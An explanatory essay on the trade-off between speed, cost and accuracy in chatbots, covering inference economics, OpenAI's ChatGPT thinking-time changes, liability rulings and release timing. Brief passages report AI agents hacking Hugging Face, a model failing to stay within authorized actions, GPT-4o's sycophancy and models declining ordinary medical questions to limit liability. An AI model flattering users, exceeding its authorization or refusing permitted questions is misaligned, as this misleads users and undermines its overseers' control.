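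Growth in use can absorb savings as well. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for training, so the amount spent on answers is unclear, but cheaper inference has not reduced the company's total bill. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in summer 2026, which passes savings on to customers. Customers could keep the difference or spend it on a second opinion from another model.

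### Do the costs of reasoning persist?

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that reasoning models have created a lasting cost. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but pays for inference with every answer. Ord thinks reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer reasoning well, so users benefit only if somebody pays for the extra tokens each time.

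Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning is an inefficient substitute for inference. He compared two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. Each further gain of that size would require another 100-fold increase, so matching the full rise from inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

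Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of any given ability falls quickly, by very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Developers can train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and buy better chips. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold estimate weak, because OpenAI's graphs had few data points and no numbers on the computation axis, and training methods have probably improved since then.

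Epoch AI acknowledges that the measured decline in prices may overstate the real one, because small models that imitate large ones tend to be more brittle and do particularly well on benchmarks. It also acknowledges that models may need to be a minimum size to be generally capable, in which case prices would eventually fall more slowly.

Ord's figures for long tasks look much worse than Redwood Research's 3%. In a passage discussed on Hacker News, he puts GPT-5 at about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. At the limit of its abilities, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a person would. These are older models, and the results depend on how much spending each calculation allows before the model stops. A developer who insists on the last few percentage points of success can easily pay many times the average cost.

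Both sides can be right, because Ord is mainly concerned with the newest abilities and Epoch AI with abilities models already have. Once a model can calculate drug doses to a fixed standard of accuracy, costs should fall for someone who needs only that standard, but they may keep rising for someone who always wants the most accurate model on the market.

### A fixed ratio and a shrinking bill

A careful answer may always cost several times as much as a quick one, as Xing argued about estimating uncertainty. In the example, the ratio is 20 to 1, and it stays the same if every token becomes cheaper, but the difference in dollars shrinks. If a developer gave careful answers to a hundred million questions a day, the extra running cost would be $3.8 million a day at the original prices, $380,000 after one tenfold fall, and $38,000 after two. Two tenfold falls would take less than two years at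 Roodman's rate and about nine years at Zhu's.

The ratio still matters when a developer's chips are already busy, because one careful answer then takes the place of 20 quick ones, whatever a token costs. Epoch AI says demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply. In an analysis of a possible shortage, it warned that if current trends continue, access to the most advanced models will become more expensive and everyday users will shift to smaller ones. It also expects those smaller models to catch up quickly with today's best, so users needn't get worse answers than they do now.

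Scarce computing capacity is another reason to run careful checks in the background. A chatbot has to answer when the user asks, often when demand is high, but a system that checks yesterday's reports can run overnight on idle chips. Zhu notes that some sellers charge less than the list price for work submitted in batches. This discount lowers the break-even price for the overnight report but doesn't help a user who needs an immediate answer.

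## What pushes developers toward speed, and what toward accuracy?

Cheaper inference makes careful answers more affordable, but it doesn't give developers a reason to provide them. Slow answers cost developers money and may annoy users, and developers may lose nothing from a wrong answer if nobody notices it. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT since August 2025 are a well-documented example of adjusting the balance between speed and accuracy for a mass audience.

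### The rise and fall of a router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked from a menu of models that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess". In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the menu with a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, from 7% to 24%.

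The launch still went badly. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users missed older models and resented losing control. Some suspected OpenAI of sending them to cheaper models to save money. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing, and within days it let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. At launch, it had also cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning messages. It raised the limit to 3,000 a week after they complained, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

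In December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "to maximize choice". But an unnamed source told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

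Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months, but OpenAI shortened their thinking time in the meantime.

| Date | Change | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | A router chooses between fast and reasoning models | All |
| September 2025 | A shorter thinking time, Standard, replaces Extended as the default | Plus |
| December 2025 | The fast model becomes the default, without a router | Free, Go |
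| 10 January 2026 | OpenAI lowers Standard and Light thinking time, and Extended by mistake | Paid |
| 3 February 2026 | OpenAI lowers Standard slightly again | Paid |
| 4 February 2026 | OpenAI restores Extended | Paid |
| 14 September 2026 | ChatGPT stops switching from Instant to Thinking by itself, except for safety | Plus, Pro |

OpenAI gave much the same reason for the cuts each time. In September 2025 it wrote that "users wanted quicker responses in 'Thinking' mode", as The Hans India's *OpenAI Introduces New ‘Thinking’ Speed Modes for ChatGPT Premium Users* reported. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI says it made the January cut because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It describes such changes as the result of continuing experiments on balancing quality and speed, but gives no figures for how much faster the answers became or how many more were wrong.

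In early December 2026, the defaults still favoured speed for people who don't pay. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free and Go users get GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, and can press a button marked Think for harder questions. (The October release notes name GPT-6 Luna instead.) Plus subscribers choose between Instant, Medium and High, and more expensive plans add higher levels. OpenAI's guide doesn't say which level is the default for paying users. ChatGPT Business still has automatic thinking, a setting that lets the chatbot think for longer when Instant is selected.

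### Did users really prefer speed?

WIRED's account relies on one unnamed person. OpenAI has not published the data, so even if that person was right that daily users fell, outsiders can't tell how large the fall was or whether the router caused it. Other events that autumn could also have affected usage, including Google's release of Gemini 3 in November.

Cost is a rival explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the December change as a saving that OpenAI could present as an improvement. The saving could have been large. If a slow answer costs 20 times as much as a fast one, as in the earlier example, the average answer costs 1.19 times as much as a fast one when 1% of answers are slow, and 2.33 times as much when 7% are. That rise in slow answers would nearly double the total bill. The real increase was probably smaller, because Altman's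 figures count users, who may ask for only one slow answer among many.

OpenAI's pricing also gives it a reason to prefer fast answers in ChatGPT. A Plus subscriber pays the same $20 whether the model thinks for two seconds or two minutes, so every extra second reduces OpenAI's margin. A software company that pays per token covers the cost of longer reasoning itself. In February 2026, OpenAI also began showing advertisements to Free and Go users in the United States. More exchanges presumably mean more places for advertisements, which would be another reason to answer quickly.

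OpenAI may have acted on both impatience and cost. But the finding that users prefer faster responses is weaker than it sounds, because people notice a wait but usually can't see the error it prevented. If someone asks ten questions a day for two weeks, and fast answers are wrong 2% of the time and slow ones 1%, the slow answers prevent 1.4 errors. If this person notices a third of errors, as people did in the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, the benefit they notice is about half an error. At 42 extra seconds each, the slow answers also add 98 minutes of waiting. A developer who compared users' satisfaction over those two weeks would measure their annoyance at the wait but hardly any of the benefit of greater accuracy.

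The user could still be right to want the fast answers. At $30 an hour, 98 minutes are worth $49, so the slow answers are worthwhile only if each error costs more than $35. But a trial of this kind would favour the fast model even if each error cost $200.

The accidental cut to Extended shows how hard it is to notice lost thinking time. Users who had asked for longer reasoning got less of it for 25 days before OpenAI restored the setting.

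Some people choose to wait. Before the router existed, about 7% of Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, and the customers who protested the message limits wanted more of the slow answers. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it recommended the model for questions where reliability was worth waiting a few minutes. Expert reviewers preferred its answers to those of the faster o3 in every category OpenAI tested, but they were presumably judging finished answers, so their preferences don't account for the wait.

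Paying users also dislike waiting. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* describes slowness as one of the most common complaints about GPT-5. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that includes faster service for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that some customers will pay a lot to wait less without giving up the better model.

### Experiments on delay

Search engines and online shops measured how people respond to delays long before chatbots existed. In 2009 Jake Brutlag of Google reported experiments in which the company delayed search results for some users by up to 400 milliseconds. People with the longest delay searched 0.44% less than others in the first three weeks and 0.76% less in the next three. They were still searching 0.21% less in the five weeks after Google removed the delay. The same year, Eric Schurman of Microsoft reported that a two-second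 delay on Bing had reduced revenue per user by 4.3%. Greg Linden, who had worked at Amazon, recalled tests there in which every extra tenth of a second cost 1% of sales, though that figure comes only from his slides.

These companies delivered the same results later, so they measured what people lose by waiting but not how much delay people would accept for a better answer. A slow chatbot answer also takes perhaps a hundred times as long as the longest delay Google tested, which is too far to sensibly extend the trend.

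The newer experiments with chatbots found milder effects. If the rate that Chen and colleagues measured on the French comparison site held for long waits, waiting 45 seconds instead of 3 would lower the chance of a follow-up question by about 5 percentage points. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, a moderate wait made answers seem more useful. Neither study measured whether people came back the next day, which WIRED's source said the router had affected.

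OpenAI has since tried to avoid choosing between speed and accuracy. From October 2026, GPT-6 could begin its answer while it was still thinking or searching, then add what it found. Users wait much less, but they may act on the first part before the rest appears.

### Customers who can count the errors

A company that uses a model for thousands of similar tasks can check a sample of its answers, count the mistakes and compare suppliers. It also has to deal with its own customers when an answer is wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, because the chatbot on its website had given him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers. The conversation was in November 2022, so the chatbot was probably an older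 type, but the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a language model.

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly A$440,000 price of a review for the Australian government after readers found fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation in it (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). Such a refund gives a consultancy a strong reason to check its work and to buy a more accurate model.

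Courts have put the same pressure on lawyers. The two lawyers who filed the brief with six invented cases in 2023 had to pay $5,000 together with their firm. Voss reports a later order of more than $110,000 against two lawyers whose filings contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. By June 2026 a public tracker listed 1,598 American court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

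The count rose even though invented references had almost vanished from newer chatbots by the November 2026 retest. Many more lawyers now use these tools, some use old or cheap models, and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake cases. Rulings may also come months after the briefs that prompted them. The tracker is therefore a better guide to careless checking than to the accuracy of current models.

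In all of these cases, the company or professional that used the software paid, not the model's developer. Developers face pressure only indirectly, when customers ask for something better or move to a competitor. Contracts help developers avoid paying. In its consumer terms as of 2025, OpenAI warned users not to treat its output as a sole source of truth and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the customer's fees for the past year.

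### Can the developer be liable?

On 28 May 2026 a German court held Google directly responsible for what its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had written. They had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and dubious business practices. One false claim was that a publisher ran subscription scams and operated under shifting names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

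Search engines in Europe have long had some legal protection when they display other people's statements. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled that this protection does not cover AI Overviews because they are Google's own content. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the overviews use their own wording, that they contained claims that appeared in no source, and that treating them as search results would have left the publishers without a remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported that the judges also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves.

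Google's immediate loss was small. The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 per breach, and ordered the company to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

If other courts follow the Munich ruling, though, every false statement about a business could lead to a lawsuit, and a little more checking would seem worthwhile. A judge model could catch many claims that appear in no source, but it would add a delay, and people expect search results almost instantly.

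The ruling protects people and companies that an AI system makes false statements about. The case concerned the publishers' reputation, so the ruling offers little to a user who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because an overview gave the wrong number.

American law has so far been more favorable to developers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to the fact that OpenAI had warned users its output could be wrong and that the journalist had not believed the story. By this reasoning, warning users to check answers helps protect the developer. The judges in Munich refused to shift the burden of checking to users in this way.

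Users who suffer harm themselves may have a better chance of compensation under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume the defect if the technology makes the case too hard to prove. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms.

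The harms it covers are limited.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Purely financial loss, such as money lost on a bad investment tip |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to reputation |
| Damage to property, unless it is used only for work | Damage to the defective product itself |
| Loss or corruption of data not used for work | Losses suffered by companies |

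Neither the Munich publishers nor the Australian government could therefore have used the directive. A patient injured by a wrong drug dose might be able to, but the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

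A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information in the same sense. An injured user could reply that a newspaper is a printed object that happens to carry advice, whereas a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so dangerous answers show that the software itself is defective. Until courts settle the point, developers can't easily estimate their legal risk. The European Commission also proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue when someone's fault led to harm from AI, but abandoned them in 2025.

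### Does the market supply too little accuracy?

Economists have a standard argument for why a market might supply too little accuracy. In a 1970 paper on used cars, George Akerlof showed that if buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and sellers of good cars withdraw. Chatbot users are in a similar and often worse position, because the buyer of a bad car finds out when it breaks down, but a user given a wrong date of birth may never discover the error. Accuracy might be undersupplied even if users were well informed, because part of the harm from errors falls on other people, such as a lawyer's client or a publisher in Munich.

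The earlier example can show how the two problems differ. Each slow answer costs about $0.39 more, including the user's time, and slow answers contain 5 fewer errors per 100. Suppose each error does $15 of harm in total and users pay for the extra computation.

| | Errors cost the user $9 and others $6 | Errors cost the user $6 and others $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the slow answer to everyone | $0.75 | $0.75 |
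| Value to a user who knows the error rates | $0.45 | $0.30 |
| Value to a user who notices a third of errors | $0.15 | $0.10 |

In both columns, the slow answer is worth more than $0.39 to everyone combined, but the user who notices a third of the errors prefers the fast one. Learning the true error rates would change that user's choice in the first column but not in the second, where too much of the harm falls on others.

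The fast answer is better for everyone when an error does less than $7.76 of total harm. If users bear 60% of the harm and notice a third of that share, they will choose the slow answer by themselves once an error costs more than about $39. The market fails for errors between those two amounts, which might include a wrong opening time that spoils an afternoon, or a mistake in a form that somebody has to send again.

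Defenders of the market reply that users don't need to spot each error themselves. Journalists report embarrassing errors, firms such as Artificial Analysis publish comparisons, and business customers can require accuracy in their contracts. Developers behave as if accuracy attracts customers. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.5 Instant for making fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor in medicine, law and finance, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*. The best score on AA-Omniscience also rose steeply within a year, though no law required developers to improve it.

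That is good evidence that competition improves models, but weaker evidence about how long a developer lets them think. As Ord pointed out, a developer pays for training once but for thinking time with every answer, and the scores it publishes often come from effort settings that few people use. OpenAI made its models more accurate in the same months that it cut ChatGPT's default thinking time. This may have been good for users, since a better fast model spares them the wait, but they had no figures to judge it by.

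Contracts do less than they could to push developers toward accuracy. A hospital or bank can test a model before signing and demand compensation for mistakes, but people using a free chatbot have no bargaining power, and they also get the smallest model by default.

### Liability, disclosure or a choice of modes

Of the usual remedies, only liability makes a developer pay for harm to people who never used its product. It doesn't require anyone to decide in advance how long a model should take to answer. But it works only when somebody notices the harm, traces it to a model's answer and sues. In the earlier estimate for doctors, lawsuits cost the provider $333 per diagnostic error, which is about 3% of the harm if the average patient loses $10,000.

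Developers who fear lawsuits may choose the cheapest protection, which is to have the model decline questions about medicine or named companies. This saves the developer money but leaves people without answers that would mostly have been right. If liability depended partly on whether the developer had run reasonable checks, developers would have more reason to have their models answer carefully.

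Disclosing error rates is cheaper and directly addresses what users don't know, but the choice of figure matters. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, on prompts about finance, medicine and law. Users can't tell from this how many answers still contain errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* shortened the claim to 62% fewer factual errors, which measures the number of errors rather than the number of answers containing them.

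Even a careful benchmark can mislead once it reaches the news. Voss, for example, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis had listed 11%. It would be more useful to disclose how often the default setting gives a wrong answer in ordinary conversations, and how much that rate falls if the user waits longer. People would trust these numbers only if an outside tester produced them.

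Letting users choose the mode costs the least, and users know how much an error would matter to them. OpenAI has moved steadily in this direction, with a Think button for free users and a slider for subscribers. But early figures show that few free users choose reasoning themselves. Fewer than 1 in 100 used it on a given day when they had to ask for it, compared with 7 in 100 when a router selected the mode automatically. Part of the gap arose because free users had only limited access to reasoning before the router was introduced. But most people also leave a default alone, and someone who doesn't suspect that a question is hard has no reason to press the button.

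A choice of modes therefore works better with a classifier that overrides the default on high-stakes questions, like the one in the earlier example. OpenAI already does something similar. It kept automatic switching for safety purposes when it removed the rest, and it could extend that exception to questions about drug doses.

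## Should a release wait until errors are rarer?

A developer that has finished training a model can release it immediately or spend months looking for and fixing errors first. In the meantime, people use something else, which may be an older model that makes more mistakes.

### Arguments for waiting and for releasing

The main argument for waiting is that even a rare error reaches many people through a widely used product. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Errors can also make users lose trust in a product, and they may then ignore its right answers too.

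Some people also worry that users who get used to accepting answers unchecked will keep doing so. Most of the overreliance experiments described earlier were too short to show how long such habits last. Hundreds of millions of people already formed their habits with earlier chatbots, so this worry is a stronger reason to delay a new kind of product than a new version of ChatGPT.

Releasing early brings the benefits sooner and reveals errors that testers did not think to look for. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* cites the costs of misinformation as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without deployment.

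Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume that society learns about the risks over time, but in their model it is best for adoption to start slowly and speed up later. Both papers deal with the spread of AI through a whole economy, so they are only an indirect guide to when a developer should release one chatbot.

### What would people use instead?

Suppose a fix takes two months whether or not the developer releases the model now. People get the fixed model on the same date either way, so its quality doesn't affect the decision. If the unfixed model has a net value of u per month, and whatever people would otherwise use has a net value of a per month, the gain from waiting is 2 × (a − u). Waiting is better only if the unfixed model would be worse than the alternative during those two months.

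Suppose people ask a hundred million factual questions a day, or six billion in two months. Suppose also that the old model gets 4% wrong, while the new model gets 3% wrong without fixes and 2% with them.

| | Errors in the two months | Error rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 180 million | 2% |
| Wait | 240 million | 2% |

Waiting leads to 60 million more errors than releasing early. The early release does make 60 million errors that the fixed model would not have made, but nobody can use the fixed model in those two months under either plan.

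Counting errors can mislead if the new model's errors are worse. Suppose the new model, if released now without fixes, would give a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000, unlike the old one. That would make 60,000 dangerous answers in two months. If an ordinary error costs $0.50, releasing now avoids $30 million of ordinary harm, so waiting is better if each dangerous answer costs more than $500. Waiting could also be better if people became complacent and accepted more errors from the new model than from the old one.

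If a release waits, people sometimes have an alternative that is more reliable than any chatbot. In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts after they produced false headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Without the summaries, readers would have seen the alerts that journalists had written. The summaries saved readers only a few seconds, so a few false headlines were enough to outweigh the benefit.

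### When waiting can still pay

This argument assumes that the developer knows how good the unfixed model is. Often it doesn't, and a delay gives it time to find out. Let q be the chance that the model has a hidden fault that makes it worse than the old one, and h the harm such a fault does per day, measured in days of benefit from a good release. If the developer would need t days to notice the fault and withdraw the model, then a delay of D days that is certain to reveal the fault pays if

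q × h × t > (1 − q) × D.

Suppose a release has a 10% chance of a fault that does ten times as much harm per day as a good release does good. A two-week delay for testing is worthwhile if the fault would otherwise last about 13 days or more, or about 25 days if the tests catch only half of such faults. Factual errors are more likely than most faults to last that long, because users often don't notice them.

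Developers have a stronger reason to wait when they can't undo a release. In summer 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI could not pull back the model's parameters once people had them, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released two downloadable models on 5 August. With a downloadable model, releasing now and fixing errors later doesn't lead to the same result after two months as waiting, because some people keep using the unfixed copy.

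*Real Option AI* (2025), a theory of when AI companies release models, similarly distinguishes cheap, reversible patches from costlier changes that are hard to reverse, and predicts that companies will make the patches often and the costlier changes rarely. Updates to ChatGPT are usually reversible because OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and can restore the previous version.

Some errors cause irreversible harm, such as when a patient takes a wrong dose. But the old model also gives wrong doses, so the comparison should include such injuries from both models and give each one heavy weight. They favour waiting only if the new model causes more of them than the old one.

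A launch might also make the fix less likely, because the engineers move on to the next model. In the example, releasing now avoids one error per 100 answers for two months. If launching cuts the chance of a fix from 90% to 50%, it also adds an expected 0.4 errors per 100 answers for as long as the model is used after those two months. Waiting then prevents more errors than it causes only if people use the model for more than five further months. GPT-5 was available in ChatGPT for only about six months, and newer models replaced it as the default before that, so even a large drop in the chance of a fix might not justify the delay. A launch can also speed up repairs, since public embarrassment gives a company a reason to hurry.

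### Five cases

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, says that testers had up to six months and found dangerous capabilities two months in. A few weeks of testing would probably have missed them.

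The delay also left ChatGPT users with a less accurate model for more than three months. From November 2022 they had a GPT-3.5 model, and in OpenAI's own factuality tests GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest model of that type. But some of GPT-4's accuracy came from training that OpenAI gave it during the delay, partly based on what the company learned from the public's use of ChatGPT.

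Meta waited much less with Galactica, a language model meant to help scientists. It launched a public demo on 15 November 2022 and took it down after three days of intense criticism, according to an MIT Technology Review article reproduced in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022). The model wrote plausible scientific nonsense, and scientists could already search the literature without it, so it could easily have been worse than no model.

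Critics found Galactica's faults so quickly that a few weeks of trials with a hundred scientists would probably have revealed them. Taking down the demo limited the harm, but anyone could still use the code (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*).

In a February 2023 advertisement, Google's chatbot Bard gave a false answer to a question about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope, an error often blamed on haste. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in a day, as Olson (2023) reported in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. Bard was not yet open to the public, so waiting longer to release it would not have prevented the error, but Google could have checked the advertisement in minutes.

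The fall in Alphabet's shares is also weak evidence that investors punish errors. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger link the fall to the error, but also to a disappointing company event and to fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Investors with those fears presumably wanted Google to move faster.

Google tested its search summaries, AI Overviews, for much longer. It offered an earlier version as an experiment for a year before releasing the feature to everyone in the United States in May 2024, according to 9to5Google (2024). Within days of the release, users were sharing answers that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on pizza.

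Google says in *AI Overviews*, its account of what went wrong, that it had tested the feature with typical queries, deliberate attacks and a share of real search traffic. But hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, and the system repeated the advice of one of the few pages on the subject, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google also says that many of the circulating screenshots were fake and that some people seemed to be trying to provoke errors.

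Google made more than a dozen technical changes within about two weeks, such as showing fewer summaries for nonsensical questions and relying less on forum posts. This supports the claim that real use reveals errors that testing misses, though more strongly for strange questions than for ordinary ones. Google reported that fewer than one in 7 million queries led to a summary that broke its content policies, but those policies concern harmful or obscene material, so the figure doesn't measure how often summaries were wrong. The same feature produced the false claims in the Munich case two years later.

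When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o too agreeable in April 2025, people already had a better alternative in the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company followed the users' ratings.

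OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. Another two months of the same tests would probably not have helped, because more satisfied users would have made the update look even better. One test designed to detect the problem might have stopped the release in an afternoon. In June 2025 OpenAI also withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week, when automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

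### Starting with a few users

A developer can learn from real use without releasing a new model to everyone. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that harms are discovered while the damage can still be limited. If a chatbot sends 1% of its hundred million daily questions to the new model, a fault that affects one answer in 100,000 will appear about ten times a day, compared with 1,000 times a day after a full release. In two weeks the developer could see about 140 examples.

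A small trial will reveal errors only if the developer looks for them. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o measured whether users liked the answers and therefore missed the fault. To find factual errors, the developer would have to check a random sample of answers against reliable sources, because users notice only some mistakes. Early users may also differ from later ones, since people who volunteer for an experiment may ask fewer absurd questions than people trying to get funny answers to share.

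Developers can learn some things about a model without releasing it to new users. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal items to see whether it respected security boundaries. A developer can also rerun old questions with known answers on a new model and look for mistakes the old model didn't make.

A staged release therefore weakens the case for a long delay. It allows much of the learning that Gans values, and its early phase resembles the slow start in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. It works less well for very rare harms, which may not occur in a small trial, or for a model that people can download and copy.

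### The delays of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI delayed Astra, one of its most advanced models. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

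OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its training against unwanted behaviour. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. It then released GPT-6 Astra in stages, first to selected organizations and then to paying users, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

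All of these decisions concerned security or unauthorized action. A model that can break into other companies' computers may do irreversible harm, and the older model that people would otherwise use is less capable of it, which are both reasons to wait. These reasons usually don't apply to factual errors, because a new model tends to make fewer of them than the one it replaces and the developer can correct the model after release.

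Releases delayed over accuracy are harder to find. The nearest examples are voice assistants. In February 2025 Amazon postponed the public release of its new Alexa by at least a month, partly because the assistant had answered test questions incorrectly, according to a Washington Post report summarized in PYMNTS's *Amazon Reportedly Delaying Updated Alexa Over Incorrect Answers*. Amazon had already missed its original target of early 2024. Fortune (2025) attributed that earlier delay partly to generative AI's tendency to state falsehoods with authority.

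Apple postponed new features for its assistant, Siri, in spring 2025. The head of Siri told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025). That figure reflects every kind of failure, not only false statements. In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025).

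In both cases the existing product was a strong alternative. The old Alexa fetched prewritten replies from a database, so it could answer fewer questions but seldom invented anything. An upgrade that misunderstood a familiar command or made up a fact could have left Alexa owners worse off, and waiting is worthwhile when that is the risk. ChatGPT's users are in a different position because the model they would keep using during a delay also makes things up.

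Developers have also withdrawn products after release because of false statements. In November 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a tool for software developers, after Gemma generated a false sexual assault allegation against a US senator, according to Engadget's *Google removes AI model after it allegedly accused a senator*. Google still let programmers build the model into their own software. It said it had never intended non-developers to ask Gemma factual questions through AI Studio.

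### Less time for testing

Outside testers have often had little time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). A person who had tested o3 called the haste reckless. OpenAI replied that automating some of its tests had let it finish sooner, and that it had tested its models and reduced catastrophic risks.

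The evidence in published documents is more mixed. The examples below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by the blogger miclchen, who compiled them with an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR and SecureBio are independent organizations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various outside experts | About 2.5 months before launch |
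| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

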